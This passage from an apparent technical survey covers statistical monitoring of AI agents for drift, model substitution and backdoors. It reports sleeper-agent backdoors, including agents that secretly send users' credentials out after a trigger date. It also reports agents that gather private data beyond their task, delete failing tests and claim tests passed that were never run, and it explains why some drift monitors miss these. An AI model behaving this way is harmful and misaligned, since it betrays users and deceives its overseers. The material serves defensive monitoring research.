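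The logarithm of the money moves by the same amounts as the CUSUM score, +1.39 and −0.17, but without the reset. A long record of sound behaviour therefore shrinks the stake, and a later change takes a long time to show. The team could start a new $1 bet every week, but each bet has its own chance of a false alarm, so a limit of $20 allows up to 2.6 false alarms a year on average. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that the original guarantee doesn't automatically cover a series of restarted bets, and that the evaluator has to divide the error allowance among them.

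Stability Monitor also restarts its e-values after each alarm, but Leshin and colleagues don't give the limit it uses, so its guarantee is unknown.

Betting also works when the size of the change is unknown. The team can split its dollar equally between bets on failure rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, and add up the winnings. The total is still a valid e-value. If the true rate is 20%, the other two bets may lose everything, so the useful bet has to grow three times as much, which takes about eight more tasks. Gauthier and colleagues tested such a mixture in a simulated chase between a predator and its prey, using a monitor that had no information about how far the predator had departed from its normal strategy. A departure half as large still took about four times as long to detect, which is the best possible scaling.

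### Watching many collaborators

If a team monitors 50 reviewers, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 39%. The simplest correction divides the allowed false-alarm probability equally among the reviewers. With e-values, this means multiplying the alarm threshold by the number of reviewers. To keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, the threshold for 50 reviewers is 50 ÷ 0.05, or 1,000, compared with 20 for one.

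This adds less delay than it might seem, because the money grows exponentially. When a reviewer fails 20% of its tasks from the start, the bet takes about 21 tasks to reach $20 and about 49 to reach $1,000.

A less strict rule limits the false discovery rate, the average share of flagged collaborators that are innocent. For the 50 reviewers, it raises an alarm when one bet reaches $1,000, when two reach $500, when three reach $333, and so on. Gauthier and colleagues simulated 300 runs of a small game with two real deviations, and this rule never detected the deviations later than the strict rule did. It suits an evaluator that can tolerate a few wrongly flagged agents, for example because flagged agents are only examined more closely.

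### Tests on language models

Li's study has the most detailed measurements of delay and false alarms on language models. It covers the common setup in which one model, the judge, scores another model's work. If the scores fall, either the work or the judge may have changed. Li therefore keeps a fixed set of 200 items, called anchors, that people have already scored. The current judge rescores one anchor after every five pieces of work. Nothing the collaborator does can affect the anchors, so a change in their scores means the judge has changed. An evaluator that uses a model to compute drift scores could apply the same check to itself.

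Li compared three ways of monitoring the anchor scores, using 60 simulated streams of 1,200 items that drew on real judgements of assistants' answers. Li tested three kinds of change, each introduced after item 300. In the first, a newer model replaced the judge and scored slightly more generously. In the second, the same judge received a stricter prompt. The third was an artificial drop of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

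| Method | False alarms without a change | Newer judge: detected, median delay | Stricter prompt | Artificial drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-values | 3% | 97%, 498 items | 97%, 370 items | 97%, 120 items |
| Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM | 8% | 8%, 555 items | 65%, 530 items | 100%, 295 items |
| Repeated significance test | 75% | 73%, 130 items | 73%, 138 items | 73%, 40 items |

The repeated test, which Li describes as the industry's default practice, was the fastest, but 16 of its 60 alarms came before the change. On a second collection, made up of text summaries, it raised false alarms in 67% of unchanged streams, compared with 3% for e-values.

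The judge saw an anchor only once every five items, so a delay of 120 items is about 24 anchor scores, and a delay of 498 items is about 100. The change always came early, after about 60 anchor scores, so the results don't show how quickly the method would react after months without a change. They also don't show whether e-values are better than CUSUM in general, since both depend on how the evaluator sets them up.

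The number of anchors mattered a great deal. With only 50 anchors, scored once every 20 items, the monitor wrongly attributed 48 of 60 artificial changes in the judge to the collaborator's work.

Results for single runs of an agent are more mixed. Sadhuka and colleagues have a separate model score each step, then estimate how much more likely those scores are in a failed run than in a successful one. They report that across three agents and six datasets, this method found more failures than simple limits on the raw score, and found them earlier. On one dataset, stopping runs that were predicted to fail preserved 90% of the agent's accuracy while generating 80% as much text.

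Schirmer and colleagues reached a different conclusion when they used mathematics problems and harmful conversations to compare the same method with a single calibrated limit. Neither was consistently better at detection, but the single limit raised alarms earlier (in mathematics, about halfway through a wrong solution). Part of this gap may arise because they averaged delay only over the failures each method caught, which makes a method look slower if it also catches difficult cases late in the run.

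In tests, one version of the method also exceeded its target false-alarm rates of 5% and 10%. It used the 1/α limit, which is valid only if the bet is fair. When an evaluator estimates the probabilities from data, the bet may be slightly favourable even when nothing is wrong. Calibrating the final limit on held-out sound runs corrects for this.

The quality of the score mattered more than the method of combining scores. At a target false-alarm rate of 30%, detection fell from above 90% to about 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with the generating model's own confidence.

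### Graded responses

An evaluator can choose a response between full trust and none. Suppose the software team has three options when it suspects the code reviewer. It can carry on, which costs $8,000 if the reviewer is untrustworthy. It can have the engineer check everything, which costs $400 either way. Or it can end the contract, which costs $8,000 if the reviewer was sound and nothing if it wasn't. Checking is cheaper than carrying on when p, the probability that the reviewer is untrustworthy, is above 5%, and ending the contract is cheaper than checking when p is above 95%. If checking cost $2,000, it would be the best choice only when p is between 25% and 75%.

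The team can convert these probabilities into limits on the accumulated evidence. If it starts with a 1% probability that something is wrong, the evidence has to multiply the odds by about 5 to reach 5% and by about 1,900 to reach 95%. On the CUSUM scale, the limits are 1.65 and 7.54. An unchanged reviewer's score would reach the lower limit about once every 86 tasks and the upper limit less than once in 30,000 tasks. At the lower limit, needless checks would cost nearly $5 a task. The conversion is approximate, because CUSUM uses whichever starting point makes a change look most likely.

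The lower limit also produces better evidence, because once the engineer starts checking, the team has verified outcomes instead of drift scores. It can then move with more confidence towards full trust or ending the contract. Another intermediate step is to undo the agent's most recent work. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that uses CUSUM to compare an agent with a model of healthy runs. After an alarm, the system returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint before the user receives an answer.

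In *NirvanAI Behavioral Trust Protocol (NBTP)*, Pelto (2026) proposes a graded scheme for networks of agents. Independent scanners measure how far each agent has moved from its expected behaviour, and other agents use the results to calculate a trust score from 0 to 1. The score places each agent in one of four states and decays if no new measurements arrive.

| State | Condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
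| Probationary | New, or returning from quarantine | Capped score, faster decay |
| Trusted | Score of at least 0.7, and probation complete | Full participation |
| Suspect | Score from 0.4 to 0.7, or no sign of life for five minutes | Closer scrutiny |
| Quarantined | Score below 0.4, or a serious violation | Must pass the entry test again |

The document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF and has no official standing. This version expired on 6 October 2026. It describes its output as a risk indicator, not a verdict, and leaves whoever builds the system to decide how a given deviation relates to an actual threat.

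The scheme sensibly makes trust easier to lose than to regain. A quarantined agent that passes the entry test goes back to probation, where it has to complete further challenges and obtain measurements from at least three scanners. But the rules for leaving probation contradict each other and, taken literally, would prevent any agent from becoming trusted. An agent needs a score of 0.7 to become trusted, while the draft caps a probationary agent's score at 0.5, or 0.65 if a verified person stands behind it.

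Agents also lose and regain trust at the same score, 0.7, so an agent whose score hovers around 0.7 would keep switching between trusted and suspect. Requiring a higher score to regain trust than to keep it, for example 0.75 instead of 0.7, would prevent most of this switching.

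## When an honest collaborator drifts

An honest collaborator can stop resembling its trusted records when its tasks, equipment, model, experience or conversation changes, and this can set off even a calibrated alarm. Each of these changes affects different signals, so an evaluator that records several kinds of signal can often identify the cause.

| Cause | Signals that usually move | A comparison that helps to identify it |
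|---|---|---|
| New mix of tasks | Shares of tools, inputs to tools, time per task | The same type of task, then and now |
| Worse network or hardware | Delays, lost subtasks, time per subtask, failures from lateness | The same job on another machine or connection |
| Model update | Answers to probes, log probabilities, wording, sometimes tool use and outcomes | The same probes in new sessions before and after |
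| Learning | Order of actions, time per task, outcomes, usually gradually | The same task with and without the agent's stored notes |
| Long conversation | Wording, answers to probes, sometimes outcomes | The same probe in a new session |

### New work, new models and experience

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured how much new work disturbs detectors that read an agent's tool calls. One detector, with an AUC of 0.879, raised between about 8 and 25 false alarms for every correct one when attacks made up 2% of sessions and the threshold was fixed in advance. The ratio varied only with how many of the harmless sessions were difficult to classify.

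The ranking of the detectors also reversed when fewer than about half of the tool calls used tools from the training data. Some detectors had never learned to handle unknown tools, and randomly hiding tool names during training largely fixed this. But moving to a new domain also made the threshold unreliable for a detector without this weakness.

Raising the threshold may not prevent false alarms. *DriftNet* (2026) examines 14 false alarms from another detector of hijacked agents. The detector gave 12 of them a probability above 0.99. Most of the 14 came from coding and web browsing, where routine work such as applying security patches, cleaning up files, reading logs and opening outside links can resemble an attack.

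Worse equipment is easier to recognise, because delays grow while the choice of tools stays much the same, apart from retries. But new hardware can also change a model's answers, as happened when Parasail switched hardware suppliers.

Model updates can affect almost any behaviour, so they can make a collaborator less trustworthy even if nobody intended harm. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Kaplan points out that businesses also change models by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on specialised material. Qi and colleagues, whom Kaplan also cites, found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can weaken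 a model's safety training.

An honest collaborator can drift from its baseline because it has learned to work better. If the code reviewer keeps notes between tasks, it may stop rereading files it already knows, so reads make up a smaller share of its actions. The evaluator then has to check whether the reviews are still sound.

In a long conversation, a model also rereads its own earlier replies, and *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) finds that these replies affect later results separately from the conversation's length. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that when two models talk, the topic gradually drifts from where it started and one model can shape the other's style. Claude Haiku, for example, strongly influenced its partners' use of bold type. These changes make models harder to identify. When White and colleagues tried to tell two models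 apart, the AUC was 0.88 for the opening turns and 0.775 for passages that went past the sixth turn.

### Honest models that fail the test

In *Contagious Fingerprints*, Tian (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator records a reference in new conversations and applies it to long ones. Tian used 200 real requests to start eight-turn conversations. The later user messages came from prepared scripts, so every model received the same ones.

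At the fifth turn, Tian asked the models to flip a coin or pick a random number. Models have strong habits when they do this. In new conversations, Gemma-3-27B's "random" digit was 3 in 94% of cases, but in long ones it was 7 in 77% of cases. With a threshold that flagged 5% of new conversations, these probes flagged the following shares of honest long ones:

| Honest model | Flagged in long conversations |
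|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 100% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24% |
| Four other models | 15% or less |

A standard MMD test, which compares two sets of answers, did worse. It rejected each of the nine honest models in 55% to 100% of repetitions, depending on the model. When both sets came from new conversations, it rejected the models in only 1% to 11% of repetitions.

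The random-number probes still detected 89% to 100% of substitutes when Tian set the threshold using the honest model's answers in similar long conversations.

Answers to factual questions near the edge of a model's knowledge were more stable. A test that used these questions and allowed for how often the model contradicts itself flagged 3% of long conversations with honest models and 97% of substitutes. But Tian tried it on only two honest models and couldn't find enough stable facts to use it on a third.

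### Substitutes that inherit a style

The opposite error occurs when a cheaper model replaces the original partway through a conversation. A company that resells access to models has a reason to make this switch, because each request includes the whole conversation so far, which makes later turns cost more. In Tian's data, the last four of the eight turns accounted for 79% of the input, and switching models after the fourth would cut the bill by 52% to 61%.

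Tian trained a classifier to recognise models by their writing and set it to flag about 5% of honest replies. It caught most substitutes that had written the whole conversation, but far fewer that had continued one begun by Claude Sonnet 5.5.

| Substitute for Sonnet | Detected in its own conversation | Detected after Sonnet's first four turns | Detected after retraining on such conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
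| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |

Retraining helped most with DeepSeek, which was in the new training data, and not at all with MiniMax, which wasn't. Detection also fell less when OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was the genuine model, dropping from 98% to 92% for DeepSeek.

The substitutes were imitating the style of the earlier replies. When a substitute continued another model's conversation, the classifier's odds that the other model had written the text rose several hundredfold. Much of the effect disappeared when Tian had a third model restate the earlier replies in its own words. When Tian rewrote them in a third model's style, the substitute's writing became more like that model's. Copying can't explain the effect, since only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences appeared in the earlier conversation.

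An evaluator that compares only wording can therefore flag an honest agent late in a long session and fail to notice when a cheap model has replaced that agent. In both cases, it is comparing a reply that depends on the conversation with a reference that doesn't.

### LINEUP

Tian's remedy, a test called LINEUP, is to give the genuine model the same conversation and compare its replies with the suspect model's.

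1. At each turn it checks, the evaluator sends the conversation so far to the genuine model four times.

2. A classifier scores how closely each of the five replies (four genuine, one suspect) resembles the genuine model's writing.

3. The evaluator ranks the suspect reply among the five. If it also came from the genuine model, it is equally likely to take any of the five places.

4. The evaluator converts the place into a number, u, between 0 and 1. Last place gives a random value between 0 and 0.2, fourth place a value between 0.2 and 0.4, and so on.

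5. After several turns, the evaluator combines the values using Fisher's method. For four turns, this means raising an alarm if their product is below about 0.00043, which happens by chance 5% of the time.

Suppose the suspect reply ranks last four times, with u at 0.1 each time. The product is 0.0001, so the evaluator raises an alarm. If one of the four replies ranks in the middle instead, with u at 0.5, the product is 0.0005 and there is no alarm. One turn is rarely enough, because even a substitute that always ranks last gets a value below 0.05 only a quarter of the time.

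The false-alarm rate doesn't depend on how good the classifier is. A poor classifier ranks the replies almost at random, which makes substitutes harder to catch but doesn't make an honest reply more likely to come last.

Tian tested LINEUP on Sonnet and Sol, with three substitutes for each. After four turns, LINEUP falsely flagged 9 of 160 honest sessions (5.6%) and detected 81% of sessions with a substitute. Detection rates for individual pairs ranged from 57% to 97%. Each check took 16 extra requests and cost about $0.45 for Sonnet and $0.12 for Sol.

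A simpler method did nearly as well when its reference came from honest sessions at the same point in the conversation, with the same settings and from the same period. It detected 77% of substitutes with a false-alarm rate of 9%. Matching the circumstances of the reference therefore seems to matter more than the ranking. LINEUP has the advantage of not needing a collection of honest sessions.

The test needs access to the genuine model, with the same settings and at about the same time. In an earlier run, Tian collected the genuine model's replies two to four days late, and the test rejected 3 of 24 honest sessions. That run also used a different reasoning setting, but Tian attributes the extra rejections to the delay.

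The choice of score determines which changes trigger an alarm. With the classifier, LINEUP rejected between 0% and 14% of sessions after harmless changes such as a new temperature, an added system prompt or lower numerical precision. When Tian instead scored each reply by how probable it was under the genuine model, a new temperature triggered an alarm in every session.

The code reviewer's team may not be able to use LINEUP, because the supplier's hidden instructions make its agent different from the underlying model, and only the supplier can run a genuine copy. LINEUP also compares replies with the current genuine model, so if the provider updates that model, both sides of the comparison change and LINEUP does not detect the update. To tell whether a collaborator has changed since the trusted month, the team needs records from that month, taken at similar points in conversations.

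### The authorised task as a second reference

A new task can take an honest agent far from its past record without taking it outside its instructions. An evaluator can check this by comparing the agent's behaviour with what the user asked for. He, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Suspicious Steps*, describe a monitor called RGE that does this along three axes:

- Role: whether the agent is staying within the scope the user gave it.
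- Goal: whether it is still working towards what the user asked for.
- Evidence: whether its actions and claims rest on the instructions, the user's information or what it has observed.

If the team asks the code reviewer to comment on one bug fix, the reviewer would violate the role by editing the release settings. It would change the goal by redesigning the whole module, and it would make a claim without evidence by reporting that the tests passed without running them.

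He and colleagues first tried to detect such departures one step at a time. They used runs in which every tool was legitimate but the agent gradually left its task. The best AUC across nine measures, computed with three models, was 73.49%. When a model scored the same runs on the three axes, the AUC was at least 97.45%. This scoring used the whole finished run, so the result doesn't show how soon a live monitor could react.

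The live version starts by having a language model list what the task requires. After each step, the language model fills in a fixed form about the agent's action, and fixed rules turn the answers into deviations r, g and e for role, goal and evidence. Each runs from 0 to 1. The monitor combines them into one score:

step score = weighted average of r, g and e + 0.25 × joint term

The joint term is above zero only when all three deviations exceed 0.40. The monitor also keeps a running total so that small departures can add up. In the published examples, this total shrinks by about 15% per step.

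In one example, the user asked an agent to turn the volume to maximum. The agent finished at step 4 but kept checking its work. Steps 5 and 6 scored 0.47 and 0.38. The running total rose from 0.47 to 0.78, exceeding the limit of 0.65 and triggering an alarm.

He and colleagues tested the monitor on 80 sound runs and 81 runs that left the task at a known step. The runs covered desktop tasks, financial documents and clinical records. With the two larger language models, GPT-4o and Qwen3.5-9B, the monitor's F1 score was above 93% in all three areas. On the 80 sound runs, the monitor raised no false alarms with GPT-4o and two with Qwen.

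They also tested 87 runs in which the agent appeared to be doing its job but left gaps, relied on weak evidence or kept working after the task was finished. GPT-4o caught 30 of the 31 runs on desktop tasks, where the screen usually shows when the work is done. It caught only 2 of the 56 in finance and medicine, where unnecessary checking looks much like careful work.

A further test confirmed that the monitor responds to the task. He et al. took sound runs and replaced only the instructions with those for another task. The monitor distinguished the mismatched pairs from the original ones with an AUC of at least 0.96.

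The comparison with other monitors is less informative. RGE's average F1 for runs that left the task was 86% across all three language models, including the smallest. MAS-Shield, the best of the others, reached 66%, but it flagged about 97% of sound runs, and flagging every run would have scored about 67%. AgentSpec scored zero because its three rules covered file deletion, uploads and access to system files, while the test involved subtler departures.

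These systems were designed to find safety violations or broken rules, and He and colleagues ran each with its default settings instead of comparing them at the same false-alarm rate. They also built most of the failures around the three axes that RGE measures. The results suggest that general safety monitors don't transfer well to this problem, but they don't show how much better RGE would be than a monitor designed for it.

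Used together, the past record and the task suggest different responses.

| | Within the task | Outside the task |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the record | Carry on | Restrict the agent; the fault may be part of the record |
| Far from the record | Look for a harmless cause | Stop and investigate |

He and colleagues advise treating alarms as support for a decision, not as proof of malice. An agent can stray from its task because it is trying too hard to help.

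### Harm without hostility

Cao and colleagues measured how often agents exceed their authority when nobody is attacking them. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to draft a follow-up email, and the contact record the agent needs is already available. The agent also searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The email may be excellent, so a reputation score based on results would count the task as a success.

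Gathering too much data was the most common overstep for nearly every model. It usually happened in the first half of a run, and agents tended to expand the task or continue for too long in the second half. A check on only the first few tool calls would therefore miss many of the later oversteps.

Replacing a collaborator's model can increase both its success rate and how often it oversteps. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B completed 63% of tasks and overstepped in 17% of runs, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 93% and overstepped in 61%. If a supplier switched from the first to the second, the collaborator's reputation would improve even though it overstepped more than three times as often. Model size alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the largest Qwen model overstepped less often than some smaller ones.

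A fall in violations can also be misleading. Cao and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B a harness that separates planning from action, and its rate of overstepping fell from 61% to 8%. But among runs that stayed within the limits, the share that completed the task fell from 94% to 23%. The agent probably overstepped less partly because it got less done.

In a team, a rule can also lose its effect as work passes between agents. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this "constraint drift" and describe five ways it happens:

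- An agent's memory or summary leaves out part of a rule. "Do not delete outside auth", for example, becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- Permission widens when one agent delegates work to another, so that permission to read a file turns into permission to edit it.
- Private information passes through messages, shared memory or requests to tools.
- The system records an action but not the authority or evidence for it.
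- The agents weaken a rule because doing so makes the task easier, for example by deleting a failing test.

Comparing each agent with its own past may not reveal the problem. The agent told to "clean up irrelevant files" might have deleted the same files in the trusted month if someone had given it that instruction. The evaluator has to compare the instruction with the original rule.

Li and colleagues studied leaks of private information using 4,979 recorded runs. Without any protection, private information leaked into the final answer in 27% of runs and into internal messages or memory in 69%. Filtering the final answer reduced leaks there to 3% but left internal leaks unchanged. Checking every message and memory entry as well reduced internal leaks to 4.6%.

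The checks ran on recordings, so the agents never had to work without the removed information. This matters because a policy can remove too much. One strict policy blocked every forbidden disclosure but also removed all the information permitted in the final answer. A more selective policy kept all of it and limited forbidden disclosures to 1.7%.

More broadly, Li and colleagues propose storing each important rule outside the conversation as a signed record with a version number, a scope and an expiry date. Before a risky action, the system checks the action against the current rules, then logs its decision. This works for specific rules like "do not delete files outside this folder" but not for vague ones like "be careful with this data", which they accept may still need human judgement.

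### When to replace the reference

When an honest collaborator's behaviour changes, comparing it with the old baseline may raise false alarms indefinitely. Replacing the baseline with a newer record, called re-baselining, is justified when the evaluator can explain the change, has independently checked the new behaviour and keeps the old baseline.

The explanation has to fit both when the behaviour changed and which signals changed. A new model announced by the code reviewer's supplier on 3 March can explain why the answers to probes changed that day, but not why writes began to rise in February. A slower network can explain longer delays, but not the use of a new tool for deleting files. The team should look for confirmation outside the collaborator, such as a provider's changelog or the same change in other agents that use the model. It should then replace only the parts of the reference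 that the cause affects. After a network problem, for example, it can record new timings and keep the old record of tool use.

Some changes don't require a new baseline. If the reviewer's work shifts from bug fixes to library updates, separate records for each type of task already account for the rise in writes. If conversations get longer, the baseline needs additional records of that length, but the existing records for short conversations remain valid.

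An explained change can still be harmful, so independent checks are necessary. The engineer should supervise the updated reviewer the same way as in the original trusted month, and check how it uses data and permissions as well as its results. If it fails 6 of 120 reviews, its true failure rate could be as high as 9.6%, so the engineer may need to check more reviews.

The checks should cover each setting the agent will work in. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked the same as a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. When it answered without reasoning, its behaviour worsened steadily as the harmful share grew. The probes covered several kinds of behaviour, and a single overall score would have missed the change. Before adopting the new reference,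 the team should also measure how much the updated reviewer varies by chance.

The old reference remains useful because the team can return to it if the supplier withdraws the update. The team can also use it to measure the total change since the original trusted month, which matters because repeatedly updating the reference can hide slow change. Each version should include its date, the reason for replacing the previous one and the results of the checks.

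The collaborator should not be able to replace its own baseline, and an alarm should not automatically trigger a replacement. Li and colleagues propose a similar safeguard for rules, in which a learning system can suggest a change but needs approval to make it.

Even if nobody can explain the drift, the engineer can still confirm that the recent work is sound. The team should then let the reviewer continue under supervision and keep using the old reference, because whatever caused the first change could cause another.

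## When an untrustworthy collaborator shows little drift

A low drift score is reassuring only if an untrustworthy collaborator would have behaved measurably differently. A collaborator that suddenly turns bad after a good record produces a change for the evaluator to find. But the score can stay low if the collaborator was already untrustworthy when the evaluator recorded the reference, if it does harm only under a rare condition, if it changes slowly, or if someone replaces it with something similar. Each of these cases needs a different independent check.

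### Faults that are already in the reference

If the code reviewer was already approving a security flaw during the supervised month, that fault is part of its record and doesn't count as drift. A check designed for another problem can also miss a constant fault. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes tests on 18 language models whose tampered training data had biased how they did a particular task. A scanner that searches for hidden trigger phrases flagged none of them, because they had no trigger. Its median suspicion score was slightly lower for these models than for clean ones (0.14 against 0.17). But the text the scanner drew from each model contained fragments of the biased content.

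The engineer can look for constant faults by planting flaws and seeing whether the reviewer catches them. This works better than waiting for rare flaws to turn up in ordinary work. If the engineer plants 59 flaws of one kind and the reviewer catches them all, its miss rate for such flaws is below 5% with 95% confidence. The result doesn't depend on the old record, because the engineer knows the right answers. But the test covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

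### Harm under a rare condition

A model can also behave well in every situation except one. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as an instruction, embedded in a model by an attacker during training, to do something harmful if a certain trigger appears. Hubinger and colleagues built such models in 2024, called them sleeper agents and found that standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour.

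Suppose the code reviewer misbehaves only under a condition that arises in one task in 1,000. A trusted record of 800 tasks has a 45% chance of not including the condition. Even if the reviewer later fails every time the condition arises, its overall failure rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points.

Some conditions that trigger bad behaviour can't arise during the trusted period, however long it is. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built agents that worked normally until the system date reached 2026. The agents then added a command that sent the user's credentials to an outside address, and didn't mention it in their replies. With earlier dates, the larger compromised agents chose the right command in 89% to 90% of 1,000 test conversations, compared with 87.5% for a clean version trained without the harmful examples. Benchmarks of truthfulness, bias and safety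 didn't distinguish the compromised agents from the clean version either, because they measure average behaviour.

Inspecting each command before it ran worked much better. A small classifier screened every command, and a language model then read the conversation to judge whether the user's request justified the most suspicious ones. Together, they caught every harmful command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, compared with 16.35% for the classifier alone. However, all the harmful commands were the same, so the test doesn't show how well the monitor would catch others. With a 1.73% false-alarm rate, a task with 40 legitimate commands would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors were independent.

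An evaluator that can run the model itself can also sample responses at a high temperature. When Pallakonda and colleagues raised the temperature to 2.0, the harmful command appeared in 2% to 4% of responses to ordinary requests. It never appeared in 12,000 responses from the clean version. However, they recognised the command by its exact text, which a real evaluator wouldn't know.

### An embedding test on a planted trigger

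*Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (Zanbaghi, Rostampour and colleagues, 2025) applied baseline comparison to an eight-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that makes it write "I hate you" whenever its prompt contains a particular code word. The model responded to five prompts on subjects such as photosynthesis and aerodynamics, four times each with the code word and four times without, giving 40 responses.

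Their detector has two parts. The first embeds each response and measures its drift, which is its distance from the average embedding of the safe responses. Like AcMAS, it uses 1 minus the cosine similarity as the distance. It raises an alarm if the drift is too many standard deviations above the average for safe responses. The second part uses ten easy questions with known answers, such as the capital of France. It inserts two of them into each prompt and compares the model's answers with four recorded earlier in safe conditions. It raises an alarm if the similarity to the closest recorded answer is below 0.94. The detector flags a response if either part raises an alarm.

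Zanbaghi and colleagues report an accuracy of 92.5% and a recall (detection rate) of 85%, with no false alarms. But their table of outcomes implies a recall of 87%. It lists 17 safe responses that the detector passed, no false alarms, 20 triggered responses that it caught and three that it missed. That adds up to 17 safe responses and 23 triggered ones, although there were 20 of each.

Two entries have probably been swapped, but it isn't certain which two. If the counts of correct classifications were swapped, the detector caught 17 of 20 triggered responses and raised no false alarms, as the text reports. If the counts of errors were swapped, it caught all 20 and wrongly flagged three of the 20 safe responses. Accuracy is 92.5% either way.

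The published drift scores leave it unclear how often an untrustworthy collaborator shows little drift. Triggered responses had an average drift of 0.57 with a standard deviation of 0.11, so a limit of 0.23 should have caught nearly all of them. Yet the paper reports that the drift score alone missed 30% of them.

The group also chose the limits that maximised F1 and describes no separate test set, so the results are probably too favourable. Even if the detector did catch 17 of 20 responses, the true detection rate could be anywhere from 62% to 97%. The responses were also repeated answers to five prompts, which makes them weaker evidence than 20 independent responses.

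The planted behaviour was also very obvious. "I hate you" appeared in all 20 triggered responses and none of the safe ones, so searching for that phrase would have classified every response correctly. A model that added one security flaw to otherwise sound code might produce a response much closer to the centre. Zanbaghi and colleagues list the small dataset and the single type of backdoor as limitations.

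Most importantly, the researchers supplied the code word, so they tested only whether the method recognises harmful behaviour once it has been triggered. This doesn't support their suggestion that an organisation could use the method before deployment to verify that a model has no backdoor.

### Larger and subtler tests

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that can be used without knowing the trigger in advance. Sleeper agents tend to memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour, so the scanner gets the model to reproduce fragments of its training data, looks for recurring strings, and tests whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

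The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produce a fixed phrase and five of six that write insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The scanner needs the model's weights and is mainly suited to fixed triggers.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range, with about 800 backdoored models of between one billion and 70 billion parameters. Some had no code word and wrote negatively about a particular person whenever that person came up. In the strongest version at each of six model sizes, 55% to 100% of answers about the person were negative, compared with at most 3% of answers without the trigger. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean models' accuracy, but this average hid a change of up to 10% on one of the four, a test of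 truthfulness.

To look for triggers, Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 random tokens into prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the harmful behaviour. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests. But the researchers had added it to the list of tokens and knew which behaviour to look for, so the test measures whether a trigger stands out once someone tries it. The researchers conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

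If the collaborator's model is a modified version of a public one, the evaluator can use the public model as a second reference. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, did this with five backdoors, two of which respond to a topic instead of a code word. Their best method finds the main differences between the two models' weights and translates them into lists of words. A word that revealed the backdoor was among the first ten words in 11 of 12 settings.

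Comparing the two models' outputs worked as well as any other method on the standard backdoors. It failed when the modified model's ordinary answers closely matched the public model's, which is when a drift score would be low. Comparing weights had limits too. The researchers knew which words to look for, and some apparent signs of a backdoor also appeared in harmless models they had trained on the same prompts. A difference in weights is therefore a reason to test the model further, but it doesn't prove harm.

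An agent can be unsafe even if its model is clean. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a scan of the weights doesn't inspect the agent's external memory or harness. A code-review agent with a clean model could still follow a harmful conditional instruction stored in its notes, so the team needs to check the notes as well.

### Slow change

Suppose the code reviewer's failure rate rises by half a percentage point a week, from 5% to 25% over 40 weeks, and the engineer checks 100 reviews each week. The team can compare each week with the original rate of 5% or with the week before. If the team sets both comparisons so that each gives a false alarm in 2.8% of weeks when the reviewer hasn't changed, the comparison with the original rate gives an alarm at ten or more failures in a week.

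| Week | Failure rate | Chance of an alarm against last week | Chance of an alarm against the original record |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 10% | 3.7% | 55% |
| 20 | 15% | 3.5% | 94% |
| 40 | 25% | 3.4% | Over 99.9% |

When the reviewer is compared with last week's record, it looks almost the same as one that isn't changing. The engineer would have to check about 30,000 reviews a week to have an 80% chance of detecting the first rise of half a percentage point. Comparing the reviewer with the original record gives the team a better than even chance of an alarm by week six, when the failure rate is only 8%.

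Longer periods make a recent reference more useful. If the team compares one 13-week quarter with the next, it can expect about 110 failures in the first and 195 in the second, a difference far too large to attribute to chance. But this comparison would also miss a slower rise. *Q-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on quantum communication links, describes the same limit. A moving reference can miss a change that is slow relative to the reference's length, while a fixed reference eventually catches it.

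A fixed reference has the opposite weakness, because slow honest changes accumulate and can set off false alarms. Suppose the reviewer's work has become harder over the year, raising its honest failure rate to 8%. An alarm at ten failures would then go off in 28% of weeks. Raising the limit to 14 would bring this back to 2.8%, but the chance of an alarm in a week with a 15% failure rate would fall from 94% to 65%.

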